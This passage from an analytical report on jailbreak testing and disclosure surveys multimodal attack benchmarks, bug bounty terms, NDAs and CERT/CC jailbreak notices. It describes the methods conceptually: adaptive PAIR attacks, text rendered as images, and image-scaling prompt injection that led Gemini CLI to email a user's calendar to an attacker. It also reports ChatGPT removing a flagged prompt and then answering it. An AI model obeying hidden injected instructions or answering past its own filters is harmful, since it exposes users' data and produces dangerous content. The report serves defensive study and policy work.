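| Overall | Pro | 13% | 11% |
| Weapons | Flash | 28.7% | 52% |
| Weapons | Pro | 22.7% | 18% |
| Harmful content | Flash | 0% | 10.5% |
| Harmful content | Pro | 3.3% | 4% |

Enkrypt AI concluded that vision and audio were the weakest spots. On images, the figures for Flash support this conclusion, since adding a picture roughly doubled the overall success rate, but the figures for Pro mostly contradict it. The company also reported that audio attacks succeeded in several scenarios with little skill, but its announcement gave no success rate for them.

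Other testers also disagree about whether models are more vulnerable to images or text. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) gave models the same harmful prompts as typed text and as pictures of text, and the prompts succeeded more often as pictures. In the first phase of *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, plain text drew more harmful answers than images did from every model. By the second phase, the result depended on the model. So a developer can't assume that image input is weaker than text, or that it will stay as strong as it was in the last release.

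The choice of attack can matter more than the medium. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they withstand three kinds of jailbreak. Gemini 3 scored 96 on attacks that disguise a request in code and 95 on a set of direct jailbreaks. It scored only 20 on PAIR, in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the attack based on the first model's answers. Its average, 70, is not close to any of the three scores. The ranking of models also depends on the attack. Grok 4.1 did slightly better than GPT-5 on the direct jailbreaks (99.1 against 98.8) but far worse on PAIR (38 against 75).

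An attack success rate means little without the list of requests, the attacks, the number of attempts allowed, the model's version and settings, and the rule for what counts as a success. Enkrypt AI's two tests may not match on these points. It designed the Pixtral prompts to get around filters, but reported that simple prompts worked on the Gemini models. A success rate also counts a vague answer the same as a detailed one, so it doesn't show how severe a jailbreak is.

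### What disclosure can achieve when nobody can recall the model

Amazon and Mistral can filter or withdraw the Pixtral models on their own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Disclosure helps a firm that has built a homework assistant on Pixtral, because once the firm knows that the model gives advice on grooming children, it can add its own filter, restrict image uploads or change to another model. But somebody who wants that advice has no reason to install a filter, and can learn from a public report which model to download.

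Supporters of open models have a good answer about the first group. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 specialists, some of them from AI companies. The resulting paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), argues that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. Open weights let outsiders examine a model and build defences without waiting for its developer. The paper also compares open models to the attack tools that security researchers have shared for decades, which most of the profession believes have helped defenders more than attackers.

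The comparison is only partly convincing. Shared attack tools helped defenders because they could find holes and then patch them. A firm that uses Pixtral can do something similar by adding a filter, but someone who runs the model at home decides which safeguards it has. FAR.AI's researchers showed how easy it is to bypass safeguards when they had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, write harmful requests for testing other models.

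François and colleagues also report that most closed models come with content filters, but a developer who wants to use an open model responsibly has to assemble a set from tools that overlap and often don't work together. A warning is more useful to such a developer if it names a filter that stops the attack.

For an open-weight model, a sensible embargo lasts until the large hosting companies and the makers of common filters have been notified, because waiting longer protects few people. The published warning can name the model, the kind of harm and the success rate without including the input that triggers the harm. The developer can also train its next release on the findings, as Enkrypt AI recommended to Mistral. For the gravest dangers, testing before release still matters much more than disclosure afterwards.

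### AILuminate and the loss of safety under attack

MLCommons began with tests of how fast computers run AI software, and its members include companies and universities. In October 2025 it released version 0.5 of a jailbreak test under the name AILuminate, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe. Their idea was to test each model twice, with ordinary harmful requests and then with the same requests inside a jailbreak, and to report the loss:

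Resilience gap = share of safe answers before the attack − share of safe answers under attack

This separates two weaknesses that a single success rate combines. If a model answers 40% of dangerous requests without a jailbreak, its developer has to train it better. A model that refuses nearly all such requests until someone uses a jailbreak may need filters or monitoring.

The text part uses 1,200 prompts about twelve kinds of harm. The image part draws on an existing public set, with 200 pictures and 400 short texts about five kinds of harm. Each picture and text is harmless alone and becomes dangerous only when they are combined, such as a photograph of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?" Half the texts ask for advice like this, and the other half state an intention. A program then alters the prompts to create the attacks.

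| | Text | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 39 | 5 |
| Safe answers before attack | 79.89% | 83.25% |
| Safe answers under attack | 60.07% | 57.98% |
| Loss | 19.81 points | 25.27 points |

Under attack, 35 of the 39 text systems and three of the five image systems fell by at least one grade on the test's five-grade scale. The image systems' share of safe answers fell most on suicide and self-harm, from 93% to 63%, although they had done best on that topic before the attacks.

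The two parts used different requests, attacks and systems, so the larger loss in the right-hand column does not show that images are more dangerous than text. The image part included only two attacks, and one of them worked every time on one system and never on another. With five systems, changing one attack or model could move the average by many points.

Each answer went to an AI judge, since people could not read so many, and the judge made a lot of mistakes. In a check on 921 text items, it passed 17.1% of the harmful answers as safe and marked 29.7% of the safe ones as harmful. A perfectly safe model would score only about 70% with that judge. If the same error rates held throughout the attack phase, a measured 60% would correspond to a true figure of about 81%:

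(0.601 − 0.171) ÷ (1 − 0.297 − 0.171) ≈ 0.81

The error rates must have been lower on the ordinary prompts, because the average score on them was above 70%. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues accept that this accuracy would be too low for a finished benchmark. They grade each system against a reference system scored by the same judge, which removes part of the error.

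The image judge did better, with 5.5% and 9% on the same two measures, but the testers checked it only on prompts without an attack. They also gave it human-written descriptions instead of the images, because earlier research had found that many models did not understand the images well enough.

These results are little help in choosing a model because, under its rules for unfinished tests, MLCommons examined only open-weight models and withheld their names. It planned to release a full version 1.0, with more image tests, in the first quarter of 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead published a method for categorizing text jailbreaks, noted that "This is not a Benchmark release", and listed images among its future work. In June it still described version 0.5 as a draft.

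The February method addresses one cause of the problems with attack success rates. Testers have usually collected attacks informally, so two organisations that both claim to test for jailbreaks may test for different things. MLCommons now puts each attack into exactly one category according to how it works. It also wants the judge's errors reported for each category, since an average can hide a kind of attack that the judge always misses.

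### FAR.AI's minimum and the four models

FAR.AI chose a narrower aim and finished sooner. In July 2026 it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards and a ranking of four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Adam Gleave, who with Barton-Cooper called for a jailbreak clearinghouse, co-founded FAR.AI and helped write the report. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of certain common jailbreaks reliably obtains usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. The standard is based on what the better companies already do, so a model that fails is weaker than it needs to be, though passing doesn't guarantee that a model is secure.

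Timm and colleagues took 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. The full test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. To save money, they tried every attack on a small sample of requests and ran the full set only on those that did well.

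| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal. The expert had not designed them specifically for Grok, so someone who did might have found more. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that the expert had found in the older Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other field.

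The last column of the table handles zeros better than Enkrypt AI's ratio did. A search can find nothing even when some attacks would work. If three in every thousand random attacks worked, a run of 1,000 would miss them all about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For the two strongest models, FAR.AI therefore published a lower limit, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts at more than $14,000. The dollar figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

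FAR.AI's judge erred in the opposite direction from MLCommons'. On 600 human-labelled answers, it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones, so its counts are more likely to be too low than too high. If both organisations had scored the same answers, FAR.AI would probably have reported fewer successful attacks.

The standard's biggest omission is deliberate: it leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's answers because they cost too much to run on such a scale. Gemini 3's fall from about 95 to 20 on *aiXamine* shows how much such attacks can matter. It is useful to know that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstand a large set of fixed attacks, but the test doesn't measure how they would fare against a patient attacker who learns from each refusal.

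The standard covers images only narrowly. Of its 67 techniques, 17 change the form of a request, for example by turning its words into a picture of text. The techniques disguise written requests, so they don't address harmful meanings that arise only from a photograph and caption together, as in MLCommons' bleach example. Timm and colleagues break down their main results by model and area of danger, so these results don't show whether pictures helped the attacks. They scored only text answers, and their example of changing the medium is an image rather than a recording, so the ranking isn't evidence about audio or video.

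FAR.AI tested only closed models, and AILuminate's jailbreak test covers only open-weight ones, so no model has a score from both. FAR.AI recommends filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring a model's reasoning, but anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model can leave these safeguards out.

### Formal standards at ISO/IEC and NIST

Neither test is a formal standard. The closest standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems through objectives, risk assessments, records and audits. Goel and colleagues designed their benchmark to fit into it. A company could set the largest resilience gap it will accept for each kind of harm and hold back any release that exceeds it. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no list of attacks and no pass mark, so each company chooses its own limits, and two certified firms could have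 models that differ greatly in resilience.

ISO and IEC have also started work on a technical specification for red teaming, as part of their 42119 series on testing AI. Their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, is due for an update. Under the draft, as quoted by Goel and colleagues, a jailbreak is a prompt injection that comes from the user, and developers can reduce jailbreaks but never prevent them entirely. Many testers classify jailbreaks and prompt injections separately because the victims are different. If the draft wording is kept, one company's count of prompt injections could include jailbreaks that another company lists separately.

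In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and similarly general. Organisations that follow it map, measure and manage their risks. In its supplement on generative AI, NIST recommends red teaming but does not prescribe a particular test. Enkrypt AI took its harm categories from the framework, and Goel and colleagues also relate their results to it, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

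A formal standard takes years to agree on, so a fixed list of attacks would be out of date by the time it was published. The standard could still settle the parts that change slowly, such as how many attempts a tester makes, how to check the judge, and what to report when a model never fails. Groups like MLCommons could then replace the attacks as often as necessary.

### Audio, video and languages other than English

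Audio has the least coverage in these tests. Enkrypt AI announced an audio weakness without giving a rate, and AILuminate does not test audio. MLCommons's list of planned extensions includes images, video input and text-to-image generation, but not speech. Spoken requests have features that written ones lack, such as accent, tone and background noise, and a test that starts from written prompts will not show whether these weaken a model's safeguards.

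The tests by Enkrypt AI, MLCommons and FAR.AI also scored only text answers, not generated images, video or speech. For generators such as Sora 2, a buyer has the developer's own safety document but no score from any of the three. Extending the tests to generated images would require new judges as well as new prompts, as MLCommons' current judge relies on human-written descriptions of pictures.

François and colleagues listed the shortage of multimodal and multilingual benchmarks among the main gaps in open AI safety, and the two gaps make each other worse. Derner and Batistič tested seven languages and found that turning a prompt into a picture helped the attacker most in lower-resource languages, which have relatively little training text. A model that refuses a harmful prompt shown as a picture in English may therefore accept the same prompt in another language. AILuminate's image prompts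 are all in English. MLCommons publishes ordinary safety grades for English and French, and Chinese and Hindi versions are in development, but those grades measure how a model answers harmful requests when nobody is trying to get around its safeguards.

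## Image-based flaws reported to developers, and the terms on which reports are accepted

In late 2023 the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, told OpenAI that users could get ChatGPT to break its rules about pictures. OpenAI replied that its bug bounty did not cover this type of flaw, and ZDI published a warning. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a picture could contain instructions that appear only after software shrinks it, and used such a picture to steal a user's calendar data. Most developers' reporting programmes exclude the first kind of flaw and are much more likely to accept the second.

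### ChatGPT's picture policy

According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), the interface to ChatGPT's image-reading model used a customer's text as a prompt without properly validating it. With the right text, a logged-in user could obtain statements about a picture's subjects that OpenAI's policy was meant to block. OpenAI restricted what the model said about people in photographs, partly to keep users from identifying strangers.

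"Validation" is a term from conventional software. A booking website can reject "31 February" because everyone agrees on which dates are valid. A chatbot accepts any sentence, and no similar rule defines which ones are valid.

The advisory gives two dates for ZDI's report to OpenAI, 21 November in the timeline and 5 December in the notes. OpenAI replied on 5 December that the flaw was out of scope and that it would pass the report to the appropriate team. The next day, ZDI acknowledged the rejection and said it would publish the case as a zero-day, a flaw for which the vendor has no fix. It published on 13 December, either 22 or 8 days after reporting the flaw. CERT/CC allows 45 days by default, but an embargo is meant to give the vendor time to fix the flaw, and OpenAI had not promised a fix. ZDI also left out the wording that worked, so publishing early gave attackers little help.

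The advisory doesn't give OpenAI's reasons, but OpenAI explained its general position in its bounty terms, which still excluded jailbreaks in November 2025. It wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. That fairly describes the ChatGPT case, since OpenAI could have quickly blocked the reported wording and still been vulnerable to many rewordings. This is a reason not to pay a set price for each wording, but a company can acknowledge and track a report without paying for it.

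Other companies set similar limits. Google (2023) published criteria two months before ZDI's advisory that excluded reports of harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. Google might also have rejected a report that a chatbot could identify a stranger, because face-search websites already existed.

ZDI gave the flaw no CVE number but did give it a severity score. It rated the attack as one that works over a network (0.85), is simple (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and needs no help from a victim (0.85), with a high loss of confidentiality (0.56):

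Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.835

Damage = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595

Score = 2.835 + 3.595 = 6.43, rounded up to 6.5

Meltdown, which could expose cloud customers' passwords, scored 5.6. The ChatGPT flaw scored higher because it was much easier to exploit. Its score also depends entirely on the claim that there was a loss of confidentiality, but the user supplied the picture, and the advisory doesn't report that any stored data leaked. The score would have been 4.3 if ZDI had rated the loss as low, and zero if it had found no loss.

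### Text that appears when software shrinks a picture

When an AI product shrinks an image, it calculates each new pixel from several of the original ones, so fine detail can turn into a different pattern. Someone who knows the scaling method can make an image that looks harmless at full size but contains readable text once it is shrunk. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) compares this distortion to sampling a patterned ribbon too slowly as it moves past, so that the reconstructed pattern looks nothing like the real one. Researchers had used the same weakness against older computer vision systems, which required images of a fixed size.

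The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's tool for running Gemini from a command line. The testers linked it to Zapier, a service that connects apps, using a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user. When the user uploaded the picture, the tool showed no preview of the shrunken version. The model followed the instructions in that version and emailed the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

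Similar attacks worked on Vertex AI Studio (a Google tool for developers), Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI agent. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image although the model received the small one, so even a careful user would not have seen what the model received.

Trail of Bits believes the problem extends far beyond these products. But products shrink images in different ways, and the testers had to work out each one's method before they could attack it. A picture made for one product may therefore fail on another, even if both have the weakness.

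Trail of Bits did not publish the dates it reported the flaws, the replies from Google and Genspark, or a list of fixes, but it did release a free tool that makes such pictures. A small company can use the tool to test its own product in an afternoon, but the tool also saves an attacker most of the work. Whether Trail of Bits released it too early depends on what the vendors had fixed by then, which is unclear from its report.

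The abstract of a later talk, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), says that changes to audio files could also carry hidden instructions. That is plausible, since systems such as Qwen3.5-Omni resample every recording before the model receives it. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have tried most image-based attacks at only one size. A developer who tests full-size pictures alone could miss attacks that work only at other sizes.

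### Why the resizing fault fits the software model

Resizing the same file with the same settings produces the same small picture every time, so a developer can reproduce that half of the attack exactly. Whether the model then obeys the text can vary. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when a report doesn't reproduce, staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour happens about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

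People also agree that resizing an image shouldn't give the model a message that the user couldn't see. A policy on describing people is much harder to agree on. Some would want a chatbot to name a senator in a news photograph, or to tell a blind user roughly how old the person in front of them looks, and others would object to both.

The two flaws also harm different people. In the calendar attack, a stranger steals the user's data, which is an ordinary loss of confidentiality. In the ChatGPT case, the user is the attacker, and the person harmed may be someone in the picture who has never used the product.

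Finally, a developer can repair the resizing step. Trail of Bits recommended that companies stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads, or at least show the user exactly what the model receives. It warned against simply choosing a less vulnerable resizing method. Its main, broader recommendation was that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user confirms it. The narrower repairs deal only with text that appears when an image is shrunk, and would not stop an instruction in plain view, such as one printed at the foot of a restaurant menu.

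A severity score doesn't capture these differences. Trail of Bits didn't score the calendar attack, but under the same formula one value would rise from 0.62 to 0.85 because the attack needs no account, and another would fall from 0.85 to 0.62 because the victim must upload a picture. These changes cancel out, so if every other rating stays the same, the score is again 6.5.

The software disclosure process can work quickly on an AI product when the fault is in ordinary code. SC Media reported on a different Gemini CLI flaw that let an attacker run commands and send out data without any sign on the screen. The security company Tracebit told Google about it on 27 June 2025, and Google released a fixed version 28 days later, on 25 July.

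But developers can reject a report even when the flaw resembles a software fault. A researcher got Gemini to give users false information by hiding instructions in text characters that only the model could read. Much as in the resizing attack, the user saw something different from what the model read. Google did not consider this a true security bug and had no plans to fix it, according to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*.

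xAI took a similar view of prompt injection in its Grok chatbot in 2024. A researcher quoted by Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, answered the company's questions for several weeks, after which it closed all the reports as "Informational".

### What outsiders can report

Five large developers offer these routes for jailbreaks:

| Company | Bounty for jailbreaks | Other route |
|---|---|---|
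| OpenAI | Private campaigns, by application | Web form |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, by application | Open, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of one model |
| Google | None | Feedback buttons and forms inside its products |
| Meta | None | None reported |
| xAI | None | Email address |

OpenAI widened its rules in March 2026, when it announced a public Safety Bug Bounty that would accept some problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). These include prompt injections that make an agent (a model that can take actions for its user) leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff the hundreds of attempts that Google's staff might need, since an attack that works half the time fails five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But it would exclude an attack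 that works 40% of the time, and a criminal who sent that attack to 1,000 people could expect to succeed with about 400 of them.

If Trail of Bits' calendar attack worked reliably on an OpenAI agent, it would probably qualify. ZDI's policy bypass probably still would not, because jailbreaks remain out of scope, as do content-policy bypasses with no demonstrated safety or abuse impact. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to "user harm" and have a discrete remedy. On a narrow reading, "user harm" excludes harm to someone who appears in a photograph but isn't the user.

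OpenAI runs private bounty campaigns for jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that, on its own, got the model to answer five questions about biological dangers without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited known specialists and took applications from others. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) runs all year and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to its latest model for this work. It also has a public reporting form and a private bounty for conventional vulnerabilities.

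These prizes weaken the argument that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty. Both companies pay more for a universal jailbreak than the $20,000 OpenAI lists as its maximum for an ordinary security flaw. The prizes are workable because the target is fixed, so a prompt either gets answers to the questions or it doesn't. A developer could set the same kind of target for images, such as a set of photographs of volunteers whom the model must not identify.

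Google pays according to the damage an attack does. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks but covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data without the user's approval. The top rewards are $20,000 for changing an account or its data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini apps, and $15,000 for leaking data. A tester who steals data using text hidden in an image would therefore do better to report the theft than the prompt injection. Google might still reject the report if the user had set the tool to approve every action, on the grounds that the user had approved the theft.

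Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta explicitly excludes jailbreaks and problems with model content from its disclosure programme. xAI (now SpaceXAI) takes reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection at a safety email address and pays only for product security flaws, through the bounty platform HackerOne.

Neither OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty nor Anthropic's programme mentions images, audio or video. OpenAI's rule on prompt injection refers to "attacker text", which plainly covers words that appear when a picture is shrunk, but a tester with a spoken instruction in a sound file would have to ask whether it counts. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak by what it gets out of the model, so one that used a picture might qualify if it got the model to answer the biological questions. Google sorts reports by product and by damage, whatever the medium. None of these bounties obviously covers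 a tester who gets an image generator to produce a violent or degrading picture of a real person, because the harm is in the picture itself and no data has leaked.

Testers can also sell a jailbreak to a third party such as 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting its trained parameters. The jailbreak reward is a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic offer for a universal jailbreak, but it also covers narrower ones.

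### Grading and silence

The developer decides how serious a report is. OpenAI starts from the public rating scheme of Bugcrowd, the company that hosts its security bounty, but can change a rating at its sole discretion. It promises a detailed explanation if it lowers one. Anthropic uses an internal rubric for its jailbreak bounty and also reserves sole discretion, while at Google a reward panel decides.

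Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have a reason to give flaws low severity grades, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, and even it finds that they dispute severity and set their own timetables for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside biologist or security expert to apply, with appeals to an independent expert. FAR.AI would benefit from stronger outside review because it earns some of its income from such testing, but the bounty terms do give developers the final decision. However, a public rubric that explained exactly which details make an answer about a pathogen dangerous would also help an attacker see what to look for.

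Testers who join a jailbreak bounty have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 campaign covers every prompt, output, finding and message. Anthropic lets testers say that its programme exists and that they take part. Without its express consent, they may not disclose any jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", or reveal the test questions, details of its safeguards or the names of other testers. Anthropic may use and publish whatever testers submit, indefinitely.

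Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because the test questions concern biological weapons and publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would be dangerous. Silence about a jailbreak that the company has already fixed is harder to justify. Anthropic could answer that a fix may block one wording but leave similar ones working, as happened with the Spectre attacks on processors. That would justify withholding the prompt, but not the fact that a universal jailbreak existed or how long the repair took.

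The agreements cause the most trouble when an attack works on more than one developer's model. Suppose a tester finds a picture that gets both Claude and ChatGPT to answer dangerous questions. If she signs Anthropic's agreement to qualify for a reward, she needs Anthropic's consent before she can warn OpenAI. If she refuses to sign, she can warn both, but she can't claim the reward and has no assurance that her message will reach the right team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position on such warnings ambiguous, and propose that agreements explicitly allow testers to tell governments and other affected developers. They also propose letting testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret.

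OpenAI's ordinary security bounty is less strict, but it too leaves the timing to the company. Researchers must keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. If OpenAI takes longer, they still can't publish without breaking the rules. Project Zero also uses 90 days, but its deadline applies whether or not the vendor is ready.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anybody would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found mostly critical comments about the GPT-5.5 campaign on the forum Hacker News, including one from a person who was interested in the area but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Forum comments can't show how many capable testers stayed away, but because some people object to the NDA, a developer can't assume that only those who sign have found something.

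### Google's objection and xAI's automated reply

Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. The bounty is meant to collect reports of security and abuse problems quickly and reward them promptly, which Google thinks is the wrong format for content problems. Google also says that fixing content problems requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to use the reporting buttons in its products instead, because those reports include the model, the context and other technical data. This information helps staff who struggle to reproduce what an outsider saw.

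Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the second reason, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right about different problems. A filter trained on a few examples can stop attacks that share a recognisable form, but deciding what a model should say about a person in a photograph takes lawyers and policy staff as well as engineers.

They also tried Google's buttons. A user can mark one answer as unsafe but can't explain the method behind it, and receives no acknowledgement. Google has a separate form for legal complaints but warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. The buttons suit somebody who has received one offensive picture, but not a tester with a universal jailbreak, who needs to describe a technique that produces thousands of bad answers.

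xAI has a dedicated address for such reports, and xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises to take every one seriously. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received an automated reply and nothing else.

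xAI may have fixed the problem without answering the email, so its silence doesn't prove that it ignored the report. But a tester who hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, write again or warn somebody else, and an embargo can't begin if only one side has agreed to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, since an injured person could later use a developer's record of a known danger to show negligence. They offer no evidence that this was xAI's reason.

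A company could reply within a few days, giving a case number and a named contact, at little expense and without committing to a bounty. A more ambitious proposal is a central clearinghouse to receive reports for all developers.

### Legal risk and safe harbours

Anyone who tests for jailbreaks has to ask a model for things that its developer's usage policy prohibits. The developer could close the tester's account or, in principle, take legal action. Bugcrowd says that unclear laws on security testing have sometimes led to legal threats, criminal punishment and jail for people who were trying to help. It cites no AI cases, so its evidence comes from software security. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells bounty services that would grow if more companies protected testers. Still, a few such cases could be enough to keep a student who has found a serious flaw and can't afford a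 lawyer from reporting it.

A safe harbour reduces that risk. OpenAI's bounty terms, which draw on a public template called disclose.io, promise one to researchers who follow the rules. They must use their own accounts, stop as soon as they come across other people's data, report promptly and make no threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that such protection may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. However, OpenAI's terms extend the safe harbour to research on model issues, even though those issues earn no reward. A tester who probed ChatGPT's picture policy would therefore have the company's promise of safe harbour if she also followed the rest of the terms.

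The promise binds only OpenAI, so a public prosecutor could still bring a case and another company could still sue. A test can easily involve other companies. The calendar attack, for example, passed through Zapier on its way from Gemini to the attacker's email. In its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI tells anyone who tests such connections to obey the other companies' terms of service as well.

The same limit applies to testing whether an attack transfers between models. To find out whether an image that defeats ChatGPT also defeats Gemini and Grok, a tester has to attack all three, each under its own company's terms. If she tests only ChatGPT, she keeps her protection but doesn't learn which other developers need a warning.

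## The 2025 CERT/CC notice: one report for eight AI services

A tester who finds a jailbreak on one service may have no safe way to try it on others, but she can report it to a coordinator. In March 2025 CERT/CC, the coordinator that the processor companies had left out in 2017, began telling AI developers about two jailbreaks. On 25 April it published a note naming eight affected services. Both jailbreaks used ordinary language. The case for handling altered pictures and recordings the same way depends on how well they transfer between models, and studies since 2024 have reached conflicting results on that.

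### Two jailbreaks and eight services

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) describes two jailbreaks. The first, reported by David Kuszmar, affected all eight services, and the second, reported by Jacob Liddle, affected all but Meta's. Almost the same wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

| Company | Service | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the vendor list |
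|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | 27 March |
| Google | Gemini | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | MistralAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | MetaAI | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Not listed | – | – |

Microsoft may have heard through another channel, but CERT/CC did not record one. CERT/CC also gave no reason for telling Meta and X later than the rest.

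DeepSeek's status in the notice depends on what counts as a "vulnerability". The report had apparently included what looked like DeepSeek's internal settings, but DeepSeek replied that its model had invented them and nothing had leaked. It called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a fault in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The vendor list therefore gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", although the text above it names DeepSeek among the affected services. Someone who read only the status would think that DeepSeek's model had resisted the jailbreak, which DeepSeek never claimed.

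CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but added that their systemic nature heightened the risk. This description is more informative than a CVSS score would have been, but security teams can't use it to sort a list of repairs. CERT/CC also publishes a machine-readable version of the note for software that imports such warnings automatically, but that version has no severity score or CVE number. The only company it lists is DeepSeek, which is marked as not affected. A hospital relying on that version's product list would not have learned that any of the eight services had a problem.

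CERT/CC described the general idea of each jailbreak in a few sentences and listed the kinds of content it could produce, including advice on drugs and weapons, phishing emails and malicious code. It sensibly left out the exact prompts and the models' answers, but it also left out the model versions, the dates of any tests and the success rates. Attackers could have used a rate for each service to choose a target, but without versions, dates or even an overall rate, outsiders have nothing to compare later results with.

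### The January note on ChatGPT

CERT/CC had handled a simpler case three months earlier, a jailbreak that Kuszmar had found in ChatGPT. He had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, he also tried with the news site BleepingComputer, and when that failed he went to CERT/CC, which reached the company.

CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note on 30 January 2025, exactly its default 45 days later. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), VU#733789, reports that CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. Each time, ChatGPT removed the prompt for breaching its usage policies and then answered it anyway. This detail is useful to a developer because it shows that a filter flagged the request but did not stop the answer. The April note has no comparable account of a test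 by CERT/CC.

The January note includes a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson and says that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability". SC Media reported that BleepingComputer found the jailbreak still worked on the morning of publication. heise, also citing BleepingComputer, wrote that with a few small changes the jailbreak still worked after OpenAI's reply. OpenAI may have made the attack harder but had not stopped it. CERT/CC had already reproduced the jailbreak once and could have tried it again before publishing, but the note mentions no second test.

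The same note's vendor list records no statement from OpenAI, even though the main text quotes one, so the six blank entries in the April note don't prove that six companies ignored CERT/CC. The blank entries also don't support CERT/CC's claim that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services, since CERT/CC didn't name those vendors or describe what they had changed.

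### What coordination added and what was missing

A single coordinator reached at least seven companies, so Kuszmar and Liddle did not have to approach each one separately. The coordinator also left a dated public record, which shows that X had 17 days' notice and OpenAI had 50. Outsiders usually learn less than this about a jailbreak report.

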